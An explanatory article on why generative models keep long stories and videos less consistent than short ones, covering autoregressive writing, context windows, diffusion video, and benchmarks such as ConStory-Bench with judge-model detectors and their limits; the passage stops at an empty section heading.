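# Why long-form coherence lags short-form quality in generative models

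## What is long-form coherence, and how do generative models produce long works?

A long work has long-form coherence when its parts agree with one another and build toward some end. Readers expect this of a novel, viewers expect it of a film, and clients expect it, under other names, of a programmer who spends a week on one piece of software. Generative models, which are programs that produce text, images or video after training on very large collections of examples, achieve it less reliably than they produce good paragraphs and convincing short clips.

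Ma, Susilo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers in *Text-to-Text Automatic Story Generation* and concluded that language models had substantially improved coherence between neighbouring passages, but that consistency across a long story remained difficult. Their search stopped at April 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models. However, *ConWriter*, an August 2026 paper on a story-writing system, reports that strong commercial models still become inconsistent when people use them for long stories.

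A workable threshold for "long-form" is about 10,000 words of text, a minute of video, or a task that takes a skilled person hours, though there is no official one.

### Fluency, consistency and coherence

Fluency is the quality of each sentence or frame on its own. *GUARD* (2025), a paper on a text generation method, defined it for human raters as grammatical, natural-sounding English, with simple English counting as much as complex English. A fluent video has sharp frames and believable movement. Consistency is the absence of contradictions between the parts of a work. Coherence requires consistency, and also that events lead to later events, that plot threads close or stay open for a reason, and that the ending fits the beginning.

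Suppose that in chapter 2 of a machine-written novel, Anna gives her grandmother's ring to her brother, who takes it to Canada. In chapter 30, she is wearing the ring. The prose may be fluent in both chapters, but the novel is inconsistent because nothing in between explains how she got the ring back. An editor could fix the contradiction by cutting the ring from chapter 30. The novel would then be consistent, but it might still be incoherent, because chapter 2 treats the gift as important and the ring never matters again.

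A consistent story can change its facts, provided the text reports each change. Later sentences have to agree with the world state, which is whatever is true in the story at a given moment, such as who is where, who knows what, and who owns what. The brother owns the ring after chapter 2, and he keeps owning it until an event changes that.

Psychologists of reading use a similar idea, the situation model, which is a network of meanings and causes that a reader builds and updates from page to page. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), de Langis, Öncel and colleagues describe a 1993 finding by Albrecht and O'Brien that readers immediately notice when a sentence conflicts with something from much earlier, even if it fits the lines just before it. An explanation in between weakens the effect but doesn't eliminate it. So if the brother posts the ring home in chapter 20, the contradiction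 disappears, but some readers may still pause at the station scene.

Common automatic measures of text quality are poor at detecting such conflicts. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) damaged 500 human-written passages of 100 to 400 words in nine ways, which included using a language model to introduce contradictions and a program to shuffle the words. They also made a harmless paraphrase of each passage for comparison. They then measured how far each set was from ordinary human writing, in units of the normal variation between two samples of human text. On perplexity, a standard score for how unpredictable a language model finds a text, the shuffled passages were 46.9 units away, the contradictory passages 1.1 and the paraphrases 1.4. On the team's own measure, which uses the internal activity of a larger model after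 a prompt about coherence, the contradictory passages were 84.3 units away and the paraphrases 6.0. The experiment supports the distinction between fluency and consistency, but because the passages were short, it provides little evidence about novels.

Researchers use the three words in different ways. The *GUARD* raters were told that a coherent story "feels like one consistent story", which makes consistency part of coherence. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test of consistency in long machine-written stories, counts abandoned plot elements and shifts of style as consistency errors, so its use of the word covers more than contradiction.

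### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters. A token averages roughly three quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. GovTech Singapore's course notes, *Tokens*, split "She loves ice-cream" into five tokens: "She", "loves", "ice", "-" and "cream".

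To continue a text, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A small sampling program picks one, usually with some randomness and often from only the most likely candidates. That token joins the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. Producing a work piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it, is called autoregressive generation. A 100,000-word novel takes about 133,000 rounds of this process.

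In the example of Anna at the station, once the text reads "Anna turned the ring on her", the model will rightly put nearly all the probability on "finger". The error came a few tokens earlier, at "ring". A glove or a ticket would have worked as well there, and the only reason to avoid "ring" was 28 chapters back. The procedure has no step for going back to change the word. Many current models write reasoning tokens, a kind of private working, before the visible answer, and a surrounding program can request a second draft, but a single pass only adds text.

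Whether chapter 2 of a novel can influence chapter 30 depends first on the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and notes that it has to hold the model's response as well as the material that came before. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, enough for nearly eight 100,000-word novels. But the model can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response, or about 96,000 words, and reasoning takes up part of that. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same output limit and a window of a million tokens.

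A full-length novel therefore slightly exceeds the limit of a single response, so a program has to call the model several times, typically once per chapter, and decide what to send each time. If it sends every earlier chapter, the context window includes the sentence about the gift, some 120,000 tokens before the station. If it sends only a summary that omits the ring, the model has no way to recover that detail. The model's private reasoning can also be lost. The interface that Anthropic describes removes reasoning from earlier turns by default, so a plan that the model drafted there before chapter 2 would be missing at chapter 30 unless it also appeared in the visible text.

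Agents work the same way. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The program adds each action and its result to the context, and the next action depends on them. The world state of a long task includes which files exist, which tests pass and what the user asked for.

### Removing noise from a clip

Most video models build a clip by diffusion, which is quite unlike writing from left to right. *LongForcing* (2026) sets out the standard recipe. An encoder compresses a video clip into a smaller array of numbers, the latent *z*. During training the developers mix that latent with random noise *ε* in varying proportions:

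*z*ₛ = *α*ₛ*z* + *σ*ₛ*ε*

Here *s* is the noise level, from 0 to 1, and the weights *α* and *σ* set the amounts of clip and noise in the mixture. A neural network learns to reverse this process. To make a new clip, the program starts from pure noise, the network removes the noise in steps, guided by a text prompt, and a decoder turns the clean latent into frames.

All the frames of the clip take shape together. The network relates every part of the clip to every other part, an operation known as attention, so a red jacket in the last second forms alongside the same jacket in the first. This greatly helps consistency, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a clip twice as long needs four times as many. *Vorch-Director* (2026) gives this as the reason a single pass cannot reach a minute. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, a recent commercial system, makes 30 seconds in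 one run and offers repeated extension for anything longer, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seedance 2.5 video generation model* (2026).

Video generation becomes autoregressive when a model extends existing footage, because it generates each new clip from the end of the previous one. According to Google Cloud's *Extend videos*, Gemini Omni, one of Google's video models, takes at most the last 10 seconds as input and adds between 3 and 10 seconds. Extending a 30-second clip to five minutes would take 27 extensions at the maximum length, and from the second one onwards the input would contain no frame of the original clip. If a character left the room early on and returned later, the model could get her appearance only from the text prompt or a reference image supplied by the user. The newest version accepts two such images.

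Some research systems generate short segments continuously and condition each on the footage before it. They keep more of the earlier footage, but *ABot-World-0* (2026) notes that full attention over the whole history is not feasible for them either. Another common method avoids long chains of extension by using a storyboard, which supplies a still image for the start of each shot. The video model animates each image separately, and an editor or program joins the results. This moves the problem of keeping shots consistent to the still images, where consistency is easier to check. *CANVAS* (2026) used this method to make videos of about a minute and a half, and found that when the still images failed to preserve a character's identity, the finished video did too.

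### Why length is more than quantity

A novel is harder to keep consistent than a hundred separate short stories, because the number of pairs of facts that must agree grows faster than the length of the text. Suppose a story states ten facts per 1,000 words that some other sentence could contradict. Every pair of these facts must be compatible, and *n* facts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

| Length in words | Facts | Pairs of facts |
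|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 |

The novel is 100 times as long as the short story but has 11,100 times as many pairs. Cutting the novel into 100 stretches of 1,000 words gives 45 pairs within each stretch, or 4,500 altogether, which is less than 1 per cent of the total. The rest span two stretches, so a model could write every stretch without an internal contradiction and still leave more than 99 per cent of the pairs untested.

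The figure of ten facts is an assumption made for the arithmetic, and the number of pairs measures chances for conflict, not expected errors. Most pairs, such as the colour of a door and the date of a wedding, could never conflict. An author who keeps a current record of the world state also does not need to check every pair, because each new sentence only has to agree with the record. The measurements do not fit the assumption that every pair carries the same small risk, which would make the number of errors per 10,000 words rise in proportion to length. Li and colleagues found that the total number of errors rises roughly in line with length, which would leave the rate about level, and *ConWriter* reports that some models had a lower rate at 12,000 words than at 3,000.

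### Four proposed causes

Researchers have put forward four main explanations for the lag between short and long work, and they are compatible with one another.

Errors may add up because each piece becomes input to the next. *Stable Video Infinity* (2025) describes flaws too slight to notice in one clip that reinforce each other once a program chains clips together. Models may also use long context badly, so that a fact in the window doesn't affect the output, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills. Training may favour short outputs. Story research does, and Ma and colleagues found that of its two most popular collections, one holds five-sentence stories and the other holds stories averaging about 59 sentences. Or the model may have no plan for the whole work, since a model that chooses one token or clip at a time can begin a novel before its ending is decided.

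## How much worse are long AI stories than short ones?

All four explanations assume that models write well over a page and worse over a book. Researchers have mostly tested short passages by asking people which of two texts they prefer, without saying who wrote them, and long stories by having another model count the errors. Preferences and error counts can't be converted into each other, so there is no single figure for the decline.

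### Readers and short AI fiction

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) followed the same brief, which asked for excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of celebrated authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers then compared unlabelled pairs of human and AI excerpts and picked the better one in each. The MFA writers also served as the expert readers, though they never judged their own work. They strongly preferred the human excerpts, with an odds ratio on quality of 0.13 (1 means no preference, and lower values favour the human excerpts). The 516 college-educated general readers leaned towards the AI excerpts, with an odds ratio of 1.82.

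The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o by continuing its training on the complete works of one author at a time. Both groups now preferred the AI excerpts. On quality, experts had a 58 per cent chance of picking the AI excerpt and general readers 70 per cent. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal. Experts chose the human text in 82.7 per cent of comparisons with ordinary prompted models, but chose the AI text in 62 per cent after fine-tuning.

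General readers' preference is weaker than it sounds, because they barely agreed with one another on quality. When they compared human excerpts with those of prompted models, their agreement was 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. The models also date from 2024, and 450-word excerpts leave little room for contradictions. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose that length partly because they thought models could not yet balance coherence and plot over thousands of words. Even their fine-tuning used excerpts of 250 to 650 words.

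They also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54 per cent preferred the AI text. FlowingData (2026), a site about data and statistics, objected that the quiz used isolated passages that needed no sustained coherence, and guessed that readers would, for now, prefer human writing in longer passages.

Older studies split in much the same way. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists experiments in which ordinary readers often preferred AI texts, in one case over Shakespeare's work, and others in which critics consistently favoured human work. Prejudice against machines doesn't seem to explain much. In *Know Your Author* (2026), a preregistered experiment on short fiction, average ratings were 4.72 for stories with a human label, 4.52 for those with an AI label and 4.37 for those with none. Differences of that size could easily be due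 to chance.

Whole short stories are a harder test than excerpts, and much of the recent evidence on them comes from judge models, which are language models that score other models' output or look for errors in it. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of stories on 45 prompts, then converted the wins into chess-style Elo ratings. GPT-5.4 had the highest rating at 1574, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 1468 and human authors had 1464. That is a strong result for 2026 models if the judge's preferences match those of readers, but a language model may overrate the kind of prose that language models write.

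### Evidence that short stories fall behind too

*SAGE* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) found the opposite with a different judge model, GPT-5-mini, which scored 100 short stories of 2,000 to 8,000 words on a five-point scale. The 50 canonical stories, by writers such as Chekhov and Borges, averaged 4.02, the 30 pulp magazine stories 3.85, and the 20 AI stories 2.83. The AI stories did best on emotional depth (3.36, against 4.15 for the canon) and scored about 2.6 on cultural and philosophical depth.

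There are good reasons not to rely on this comparison. The AI stories came from Mistral, Gemma and Llama models in a 2024 dataset, and Wang and Zhou chose to include ten that human raters had scored as average or poor. They were therefore comparing classics that have survived a century of selection with ordinary output from models that are now old. The judge also gave almost the same scores when it saw only a story's title and author. The differences stayed below 0.1 points even for the AI stories, whose titles give a judge very little information. This suggests that the scores depended less on the prose than they should have, although Wang and Zhou interpret the similar scores as a sign of robustness.

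*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment by Ilinykh and colleagues that bears more closely on coherence. They took 60 stories that people had written about sequences of film stills and asked five models to write about the same images. Five automatic measures scored features such as how long characters stay in the story and how the topic changes from sentence to sentence. On the combined measure, humans scored 0.50 and the models between 0.32 and 0.45. With a more detailed prompt, the gap was smaller, with humans at 0.48 and the best model, GPT-4o, at 0.46. The human stories were also far less predictable. The originals had a perplexity of 13.6, as measured with Qwen3-VL, compared with 3.1 to 4.3 for the models' stories.

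These measures reward links between sentences, so a story can score well and still contradict itself. They do suggest that AI stories are modestly less coherent even before length becomes an issue. *StoryScope* (2026) also points to a difference in kind. For each of 10,272 prompts, it compared a human author's story with stories by five models, describing each story by its narrative choices instead of its wording. The models' stories clustered tightly together, well apart from the human ones. Even after the researchers edited the stories for style, a classifier could tell the two groups apart with an accuracy score (macro-F1) of 93.9 per cent. The AI stories are therefore recognisable, but not necessarily worse.

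The premise about short output therefore holds fairly narrowly. In pieces of a few hundred words, general readers accept or prefer AI fiction, and experts do so when the model has had special training.

One benchmark seems to show that models also write well at novel length. For *WebNovelBench*, Lin, Zheng and Wang (2025) collected more than 4,000 popular Chinese web novels and had a model write synopses of ten consecutive chapters from each. They then had 24 models write chapters from the synopses of 100 of these books. DeepSeek-V3 scored the chapters on eight qualities, including literary devices and consistency of character, and each model was ranked against the scores of the human-written novels. The best 2025 models ranked alongside the top web novels.

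But the average output was only 800 to 1,200 words, and the judge scored each piece independently, so a character could die in chapter three and return in chapter four without lowering the score. The synopsis also supplied the plot, and the prompt listed the eight qualities the critic would score, an advantage the novelists didn't have. The benchmark is better evidence that models write good chapters than that they can tell long stories, which is what Lin and colleagues present it as testing.

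### A test for contradictions

ConStory-Bench, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built for *Lost in Stories*, has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The team gathered stories and writing requests from seven public collections and used OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite them as prompts for four tasks. Of these prompts, 751 give the model only a premise, 432 give an opening to continue, 422 give an outline to expand, and 395 give a beginning and an ending to connect. One prompt describes a pizza shop manager in rural Alaska who runs into a bull moose on a late delivery.

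Li and colleagues sort errors into five categories with 19 subtypes:

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot logic | conflicting dates; conflicting durations; someone in two places at once; effects without causes; broken causal logic; abandoned plot elements |
| Characterization | contradictory memories; knowledge a character could not have; unexplained changes in skill; forgotten abilities |
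| World-building and setting | broken rules of the world; broken social norms; shifting geography |
| Factual detail | mismatched appearance; confused names; mismatched quantities |
| Narrative and style | confused point of view; inconsistent tone; shifts of style |

The detector works in four stages, with o4-mini as the judge. First, it extracts passages from the story that might clash, using a separate prompt for each category. Next, it compares those passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction, it then records both quotations, their positions, the type of error and the reasoning. Finally, it puts these records into a standard report so that a person can look up the two passages. With Anna's ring, the detector should extract the gift in chapter 2 and the ring on her finger in chapter 30, and mark the pair as a contradiction. If the gift never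 came up again, it would count as an abandoned plot element.

The real examples are often this small. In one story, a box of donated books is labeled "1983", but the heroine remembers her grandmother giving the books away in the late 1970s. In another, the narrator has been hitchhiking for a full decade in chapter 1 but for only about six years in chapter 2.

### What the detector found

The paper appeared in July 2026, but the models in it date from 2025 or earlier, so its figures are out of date for the best current systems. Li and colleagues report consistency error density (CED), the number of contradictions per 10,000 words, which they calculate for each story and then average over stories. The detector found only 55 per cent of the errors planted in test stories, so the true densities are probably higher.

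| System | Average words per story | Contradiction density | Contradictions per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.113 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.520 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.541 | 0.15 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.669 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.670 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.711 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 3.447 | 0.38 |
| LongAlign-13B | 1,624 | 3.664 | 0.20 |

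The best models in the table did better than Li and colleagues suggest when they conclude that most models still struggle with consistency. GPT-5 averaged one detected contradiction in about 88,000 words, or 0.09 per story, so at least 91 per cent of its stories contained none that the detector could find. By the same reasoning, at least 63 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories had no detected contradictions. Li and colleagues didn't score any human-written stories, so it's hard to say whether a careful novelist would do better than GPT-5 on this test.

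The figure averages over nearly 2,000 separate stories, which cannot contradict one another, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 could write a clean 88,000-word novel.

The systems at the bottom of the table wrote almost no long stories, so their scores reveal little about long stories. About nine in ten of LongAlign-13B's outputs were under 1,000 words. Averaging by story also penalizes short outputs, since a single error in a 500-word story counts as a density of 20 per 10,000 words. Of the 33 systems in the full results, only four averaged 8,000 words or more, and none of GPT-4o's stories reached 3,000. Differences between systems therefore mostly reflect model quality and obscure the effect of length. GPT-4o, for example, made as many contradictions per story as GPT-5, though its stories were about a seventh as long.

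The most common errors were in factual detail and in timeline and plot. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error densities were 0.224 for factual detail, 0.128 for timeline, 0.043 for world-building, 0.017 for characterization and 0.004 for style. GPT-5's total was much lower, but factual detail and timeline still made up most of it. Some models, including GPT-4o, made more timeline errors than factual ones. Stories with factual errors were somewhat more likely to have characterization and world-building errors too, though the correlations were weak (0.30 and 0.26). Style errors were unrelated to the other types. These results fit the idea that models lose track of the state of the story's world more easily than they lose its voice.

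Most models did worst when they had only a premise to work from. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a density of 0.670 on that task and 0.387 when it continued an existing opening. GPT-5 was an exception, as its density was highest, at 0.188, when the beginning and ending were fixed.

Comparing stories from the same model is a better way to see the effect of length. In Li and colleagues' results, errors rose with length much more regularly for some models than for others. The correlation between length and error count was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which is close to a perfect straight line, and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much looser relationship. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is, so these numbers don't show that DeepSeek's stories got worse faster.

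### Where the errors fall

Li and colleagues also measured where in a story each fact appears and where the text contradicts it, as a percentage of the story's length. They write that contradictions cluster in the 40 to 60 per cent range, but their averages for seven common subtypes fit that only loosely. Conflicting dates averaged 48.9 per cent, mismatched quantities 40.6, four other subtypes between 34 and 40, and confusions of point of view 12.2. Even an average near the middle is weak evidence of a cluster, because errors spread evenly over the story would also average 50 per cent.

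The distance between a fact and its contradiction is more informative:

| Error subtype | Average gap, as a share of the story |
|---|---|
| Geographical contradictions | 31.0% |
| Conflicting dates | 29.7% |
| Contradictory memories | 25.4% |
| Mismatched quantities | 23.8% |
| Broken rules of the world | 23.4% |
| Confused names | 23.3% |
| Confused point of view | 4.7% |

In a 9,000-word story, a gap of 31 per cent is about 2,800 words, or several scenes. A shift in point of view happens within a page or two, so a program could catch it by checking neighbouring paragraphs. Catching a town that moves from one side of the river to the other requires a check against much earlier text. Two points chosen at random in a story are a third of its length apart on average, so even the geographical errors are no further apart than chance would make them. The figures for individual models are less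 reliable. GPT-5's conflicting dates appeared, on average, 90.6 per cent of the way through the story, but GPT-5 made fewer than 200 detected errors of all kinds, so a handful of stories may account for that number.

Finally, Li and colleagues found that two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, were less certain of the next token in passages with errors. They measured this with entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and one bit when the probability is split evenly between two. In passages with errors, average entropy was 19 per cent higher than in the whole text for the smaller model and 12 per cent higher for the larger one. The word "ring" in Anna's station scene came at a point of high uncertainty, where several words were reasonable.

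Li and colleagues conclude that a system could watch for high entropy and run a check when it rises. That may work, but a difference in averages doesn't show that entropy can reliably signal when a check is needed. Entropy also rises wherever a writer has real freedom, for example when naming a new character, so a system that checked every such place would stop very often. Both models are small by current standards, so it isn't clear that the pattern holds for the strongest ones.

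### Newer models and longer stories

*POLARIS* compares short and long stories more directly, with 30 test prompts in each of six length bands, from 1,000 to 2,000 words up to 8,000 to 12,000. In the longest band, Rajendhran and colleagues found that most open-weight models, which anyone can download, wrote worse stories, stopped well short of the requested length, or both. Gemma 4 31B maintained its quality only by falling progressively further short of the requested length. The frontier models held up better. The team's own small model, trained on nothing longer than 4,000 words, largely kept its scores up to 12,000, so decline with length isn't inevitable. The scores measure overall quality, and coherence is one item among many.

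*When Stories Evolve* (2026) tested consistency in simulated stories that unfold over 20 steps. Among the frontier models' stories that contained a contradiction, 56.1 per cent had their first one after step 10, compared with 36.9 per cent for the weaker Qwen models. A test that stopped at step 10 would have missed most of the frontier models' failures. The risk of a first contradiction seems to have grown as the frontier models' stories went on, because a constant risk would put no more than half of first contradictions in the last ten steps.

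Later studies that reuse the ConStory-Bench method report very different error densities. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), GPT-5 wrote with the help of memory systems, programs that store facts about the story and return the relevant ones to the model. Its density ran from 0.185 with the best system to more than 1 with a weaker one, all within the range of the original study. In Wan and Chen's *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna wrote stories of about 10,000 words in a single call, and the judge found 5.4 subtypes of error per 10,000 words, nearly 50 times GPT-5's density in the original study. A later model from the same company is very unlikely to be 50 times worse, and Wan and Chen revised the judge's instructions, so the difference probably comes mostly from the set-up. The same stories scored 9.2 out of 10 for writing quality,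 which shows that a judge can rate a story's prose as excellent even when a separate check finds several kinds of contradiction in it.

The most helpful evidence would be a blind comparison in which people read whole novels by machines and by human authors, but recent studies of long stories tend to use judge models instead. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* also includes stories of at least 40,000 words that GPT-5 wrote for a benchmark. The benchmark originally relied heavily on human annotators, but the researchers used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score these stories at scale. In *From Personas to Plot* (2026), which compares stories of 20 and 100 pages, a model marked the errors and the researchers checked 20 of its annotations for each method and length.

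For *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), literary scholars wanted thousands of pieces of prize-style and genre fiction from GPT-5. They asked only for first chapters of about 5,000 words because of cost and concerns about coherence, but they noted that the quality of outputs beyond 30,000 tokens was improving rapidly.

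## How reliable are the measurements?

Most published figures on long stories come from one language model judging another's work, and the judge faces much the same difficulty as the writer. If Anna gives away her ring in chapter 2 and is wearing it in chapter 30, the judge has to connect the two scenes and check that she didn't get the ring back in between.

Comparing sentences two at a time doesn't work for finding contradictions in a story. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tried it on short tales, using a small model to check every pair of sentences. The model flagged almost every tale, flawed or sound, because sentences that agree in context can look contradictory in isolation. A 100,000-word novel with 15-word sentences would also have about 22 million pairs to check.

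### Plot holes in short tales

The same study defines a continuity error, the most general sort of plot hole, in logical terms. Take the set *F* of all statements that are true in story *f*. One of them, *φ*ₑ, is a continuity error if the rest of the set implies that it is false:

isTrue(*f*, *F* \ {*φ*ₑ}) ⟹ isTrue(*f*, ¬*φ*ₑ)

A fuller version adds the reader's knowledge of the world. In *Citizen Kane*, for example, Kane dies alone, yet reporters spend the film trying to understand his dying word. Viewers know, without being told, that nobody hears a man who dies alone.

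Ahuja and colleagues built their tests from human-written stories on Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They used language models to pick a fact from a story's first act and rewrite the story with that fact reversed, then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. Human checkers judged that about 70 per cent of the results contained real errors. The final test mixed 207 flawed stories with 207 unaltered ones, and a second set contained 200 longer fairy tales.

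| Reader | Average length of tales | Correct verdicts | Flawed tales caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English undergraduates | 730 words | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 730 words | 76% | 83% | 73% |
| o1 | 730 words | 70% | 42% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,700 words | 56% | 77% | 53% |
| o1 | 2,700 words | 61% | 29% | 76% |

On tales of 2,700 words, the models did about as well as guessing, which would give 50 per cent correct verdicts. They date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would very likely do better. The undergraduates, nine English majors who each judged a share of 50 tales, mostly went wrong by overlooking details. The models instead misread details they had noticed. They took a character's bluff for a contradiction, miscounted who was still alive, and objected to magic in fairy tales. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. On the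 longer tales, o3-mini got 53 per cent right at its lowest reasoning setting and 45 per cent at its highest.

The answer key was also imperfect, because human authors sometimes contradict themselves. Dr Watson's war wound, for example, moves from his arm to his knee between the first two Sherlock Holmes stories. When models reported contradictions in unaltered stories, the researchers had people check the reports, who upheld 8 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 37 and 4 of o3-mini's 17. A test that treats all human writing as free of contradictions will therefore count some correct detections as errors.

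### The detector behind ConStory-Bench

Li and colleagues validated their detector in a similar way, on 200 stories in which a Qwen model had planted 1,000 errors, 200 in each of five categories. The detector found 550 of the errors (55.0 per cent). It raised 622 alarms, so its precision, the share of alarms that matched a planted error, was 0.884. It did best on factual details (62.5 per cent) and worst on narrative and style (35.0 per cent).

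Two professional web novelists read the same stories. The paper's text gives their detection rate as 17.1 per cent, but their average in its results table is 13.9 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that automated checking is more reliable than human judgement.

That conclusion is too strong, because the novelists had very little time, and their result reflects hurried reading more than what a paid editor would find. They earned $1.00 a story and finished all 200 in two days. If they worked ten hours a day, they had six minutes per story, including the time to copy out both passages and explain every error. If the stories were anywhere near the benchmark's usual 8,000 to 10,000 words, nobody could have read them properly at that speed. The undergraduates in the plot-hole study received $5, with a bonus for accuracy, and had an estimated 15 minutes for a tale of about 730 words. They caught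 64 per cent of the flawed tales.

The detector's 55 per cent score is also uncertain. Li and colleagues counted every planted error as real, whereas Sclar's checkers rejected nearly a third of the errors that a comparable process produced. If some of the 1,000 planted errors were not real errors, the detector's score was lowered for correctly ignoring them.

The detector's precision is harder to carry over to the main benchmark. The 72 alarms that matched no planted error amount to 0.36 per story, while in the benchmark the detector reported 0.37 contradictions per story for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.09 for GPT-5. Because GPT-5's rate is so much lower, false alarms can't have been that frequent everywhere, and some of the 72 may have been real mistakes that the Qwen model made without being asked. Still, the best systems' detected errors are about as numerous as the detector's own possible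 mistakes. The benchmark can separate a weak system from a strong one, but it is much less informative about which of two strong systems is more consistent. Missed errors and false alarms also bias the measured density in opposite directions.

### Judging a whole novel at once

Wan and Chen ran into a further problem with longer stories while testing a writing agent that keeps a record of the world state. They asked a judge to list the contradictions in complete stories of three lengths, all written by an early version of the agent.

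| Story length in words | Contradictions reported per story | Reported per 10,000 words | Count expected at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 1.78 | 3.7 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 1.32 | 9.3 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 0.91 | 18.5 |

In the third column, the judge lists half as many mistakes per page in a novel as in a novella. Wan and Chen think this is because the judge failed to list every mistake. Their later measurements support them, because a better judging method found no such steep drop in the finished agent's stories. A judge seems to stop listing mistakes once it has a fair number, however much text remains.

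One remedy is to keep the judge's workload constant. Researchers insert a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words of the story, which in a 100,000-word novel means the last four of 40 chapters. The judge reads the entire text but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two clashing passages comes after the marker. The earlier passage can be anywhere. For example, if chapter 38 contradicts chapter 2 about a character's ring, the judge should report the error and cite chapter 2. If the contradiction appears in chapter 30 instead, the judge should leave it out. Dividing the number of errors by the length of the final stretch gives a density that researchers can compare across story lengths.

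The method measures only endings, so a novel that falls apart in the middle and recovers will score well. The exception is dropped plot threads, which the judge looks for throughout the story because they can't be identified from the ending alone. The error density still divides by only the last 10,000 words. In the stories the agent wrote with GPT-5.6 Luna, dropped threads rose from 15.0 per cent of reported errors at 10,000 words to 26.4 per cent at 100,000, and some of that increase is an artefact of the division.

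The window limits how much the judge has to list, but the judge must still keep track of up to 90,000 words of earlier text. To test this, Wan and Chen inserted pairs of contradictory statements into stories their agent had written. The second statement was always inside the window, and the first was just before it, halfway through the earlier text, or in the opening chapter. In the longest stories, the two were up to 101,000 words apart. Each pair contained a unique marker, so a program could check by exact matching whether the judge had found it. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported 119 of the 120 contradictions in the right category, and distance made no difference.

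In an earlier trial, a weaker judge found 93 per cent of planted errors in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53 per cent in stories of 50,000 to 100,000. A study that uses a weak judge could therefore report lower error rates in long stories than in short ones only because the judge misses more of the errors in long stories. Any claim about error rates at novel length needs the same planted-error test of the judge used.

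However, the planted statements were blunt, and Wan and Chen point out that near-perfect scores on them don't show whether the judge can detect subtle contradictions. They also inserted 24 control pairs of statements that agreed with each other. The judge reported 25 per cent of these as contradictions of the type under test. It raised some complaint about 79 per cent, mostly about a sudden change of style, which was reasonable because the inserted sentences were foreign to the chapter. The change of style may also have made the planted contradictions easier to find.

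### Why densities from different studies don't compare

Li and colleagues report between about 0.1 and 3.7 errors per 10,000 words, depending on the system. Most of Wan and Chen's figures lie between 6 and 12 when they count every reported contradiction. Differences between the stories explain some of this gap, but the results for DOME, a story-writing program in both studies, suggest that most of it comes from the measurement. Li and colleagues measured 1.03 errors per 10,000 words for DOME. Wan and Chen ran it with newer models and measured 6.9 and 9.6 on the stricter of their two counts.

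The two studies use different judges (o4-mini in one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the other) and give them different instructions. Small changes in wording matter a great deal. Wan and Chen ran the same judge on 20 stories of 10,000 words, with and without a line of formatting that marked which chapters to examine. Without the marker, the instructions referred to a boundary that wasn't there, and the judge missed most of the errors. Adding the marker nearly tripled the number of alarms, while the share that pointed to a real problem hardly changed.

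The scores also depend on how contradictions are counted. According to Wan and Chen, the released code for ConStory-Bench counts how many of the 19 subtypes occur in a story, so three wrong dates score the same as one. They report both this count and the total number of contradictions. For GPT-5.6 Luna's single-call stories, the density is 5.4 by subtype and 8.0 by total. The total is also flawed, because the judge filed each planted contradiction under about four subtypes on average.

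Comparisons within one study are more reliable because every system is evaluated by the same judge, with the same prompts and rules. They can still be biased, though. Wan and Chen's judge model comes from the same family as one of the models that wrote the stories, and they acknowledge that judges can favour output from their own family.

### Scores for overall quality

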